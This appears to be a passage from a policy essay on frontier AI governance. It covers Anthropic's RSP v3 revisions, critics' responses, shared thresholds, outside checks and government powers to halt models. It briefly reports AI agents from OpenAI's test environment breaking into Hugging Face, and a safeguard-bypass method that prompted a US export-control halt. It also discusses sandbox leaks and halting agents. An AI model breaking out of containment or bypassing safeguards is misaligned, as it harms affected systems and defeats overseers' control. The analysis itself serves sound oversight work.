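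In July Anthropic revised the remaining threshold again. The company would not count it as crossed if the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means a pipeline could depend on AI for most of its speed without crossing the threshold.

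Some of the revisions tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose every change, and the board must consult the Trust before approving it. Anthropic publishes a log of changes, but it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no chance to object first.

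### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others go on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The announcement of version 3 gives two further reasons. The first is that Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear enough to persuade governments and competitors to act, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The second reason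 is that some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause alone, a major sacrifice with little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account is especially useful to anyone designing a deterministic gate, partly because it doesn't flatter the company. Under a fixed rule, commercial pressure shifts from the verdict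 to the measurements that determine it.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one success. Many departments had to cooperate to make the models hard to trick into helping with certain weapons, and he believes they would not have managed it without a public requirement. Although ambitious, that goal was achievable, unlike security against the best-resourced governments. He describes the work towards that security as a choice between long shots and small improvements.

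### What the critics answered

The critics complain that people relied on Anthropic's pledge. Few of them wanted the company to keep it just because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Karnofsky partly agrees, since he holds the company responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment.

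thezvi prefers an open retreat to a quiet breach later, but concludes that what remains is "only statements of intent". He expects Anthropic to use careless competitors as an excuse to release almost anything, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at real cost. The pause in Anthropic's higher-risk training environments in August 2026 counts for something here, because no rule required it. It covered only part of the company's training and lasted several weeks, so it doesn't settle the matter.

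Williams and Freund started out critical and became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they value the risk reports, which also cover models in internal use. But they still think something has been lost, because outsiders would have noticed a pause and taken it as a credible warning. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect. They also point to promises Anthropic could easily have made without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

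### When a developer should bind itself

The argument for fixed commitments is that a developer's judgment is worst just before a launch, when it is about to start earning money from the system. The objection is that people who write a threshold years ahead know little about what it will measure. Anthropic, for example, wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chat programs.

The effect of one developer halting alone depends on its lead. Suppose a company is two months ahead of equally fast rivals and pauses for six months. It delays the frontier by at most two months and spends the last four months of the pause behind. With a lead of a year, the same pause would delay the frontier by the full six months. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead therefore makes sense, although the company itself decides whether it is ahead.

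The arithmetic applies to dangers that arise no matter who builds the model, such as help with biological weapons, but not to a developer's own accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage came from OpenAI's test environment, and competitors' carelessness didn't affect how safe that environment was. Stopping a badly contained run removes the risk that run adds, whatever competitors do.

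A developer can follow most of the rules for a pipeline that builds its own successors whatever its rivals do. It can forbid untested models in production, stop a run when a sealed sandbox leaks, and keep its agents away from the signing key. These rules delay work by days or weeks instead of years, so competition is a poor reason to make them conditional on what rivals do. It is a much better reason not to promise an indefinite pause until the company can resist attacks by the strongest governments.

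The pressure on the measurement that Karnofsky describes is a reason to change who does the measuring rather than to drop the consequences. The developer could assign the measurement to people who have nothing to lose from the result, and they would have to come from outside the company.

### Shared thresholds

If a developer would lose too much by pausing alone, developers could agree to pause at the same points. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* urged the leading laboratories to agree on safety principles. Altman and Brockman's later proposal of 30 November 2026 for shared limits on capability goes further, because it would put a gate at each agreed threshold. The thresholds could move as confidence in safety grew.

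*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of OpenAI's post, points out that OpenAI has specified neither the proposal's first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to show that people can still monitor its model. An agreement would still have to name who reviews that evidence and who can require a pause.

Rivals would all have reason to sign an enforceable agreement if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather that all held back than that all raced. Karnofsky doubts that AI companies are in that position. He believes that some firms not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an agreement needs someone who can enforce it on firms that would prefer to race. Anthropic comes close to recommending this. It favours outside bodies that would decide which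 developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

### What outsiders can block

Access and authority are different things, and most of the outside checks so far provide only access or information:

| Check | Can it block a training run? | Internal use? | Release? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | No | No | No | At the Trust's request since 29 April 2026 |
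| Evaluators embedded in the companies | No | No | No | Proposed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | No | No | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Yes, if developers adopt them | Not specified | Not specified | No date |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | No | No | Yes, in the EU | 2 August 2026 |

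Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. It sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, so their comments may come after the decision. The company says it will try to complete future outside reviews before it decides. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company cannot restrict what they publish, except for confidential information. This gives them influence, but no halt is automatic if they find the safety argument inadequate.

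Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for longer. Amodei proposed them in September, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. They could solve the problem of pressure on the measurement if a company agreed to use their results in its rule. However, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the September proposals leave open the legal conditions for stopping a running system. The White House accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

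State laws have more force but focus narrowly on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework for managing that risk. California also requires developers to follow their frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version and a justification. This makes part of the override procedure a legal requirement, although developers may explain a change after making it.

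Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the Preparedness Framework. A company can therefore put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and more modest ones in the legally binding one. In its legal document, OpenAI does promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a breach would be hard to prove in court.

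The European Commission has the strongest standing power of the group. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the provider for refusing. But this power applies to models on the European market, so a developer that never released version 41 and used it only to build version 42 could stay largely outside it.

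### What a government can order stopped

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, not a law written for the purpose, to stop an AI model. According to Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as release. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

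The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By 1 July it had trained a filter against the method and restored access in stages. The order was blunt, but it led to a fairly sensible restart, mostly because the two sides could negotiate about one known flaw. In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request under voluntary agreements.

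An executive order from early June offers little help for next time. Perez notes that it recognises the risks of AI agents but does not specify who may order a deployment halted, and that its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise compulsory licences. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding duties to stop a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's "stop" button requirement covers only high-risk systems, a category based on uses such as hiring and medical devices. Following an amendment in July, the requirement will not apply before December 2027.

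Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. That share probably overstates how often people fail to act, because a system stopped in time may never appear in a collection of harms. People mostly lacked the authority to stop systems that caused economic and social harms, and mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents and systems that caused physical harms. A law that gives a regulator the power to halt agents would therefore achieve little unless developers also had to build halts that work.

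Perez proposes requiring developers to make sure that every point at which an agent can be halted keeps working. Authorities could order an emergency interruption of infrastructure, such as the servers an agent runs on, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. Perez wants all of this in place before the next incident, arguing that failure is normal in complex, tightly connected systems.

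A regulator that can only order a system to stop must leave it running until somebody notices the danger and gathers enough evidence for an order, whereas requiring permission beforehand keeps the system off until the developer has made its case. This is the same choice of default as in a halt rule, applied to the regulator rather than the night shift. It also has the same drawback, because a slow or timid regulator would hold up many sound models.

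Requiring permission is easiest to justify for steps that a later order cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights or letting it train its successors. Existing powers are also weakest over the internal use of models to build successors, because the European rules apply to the market and the American order covered Anthropic's own staff only because some of them were foreign.
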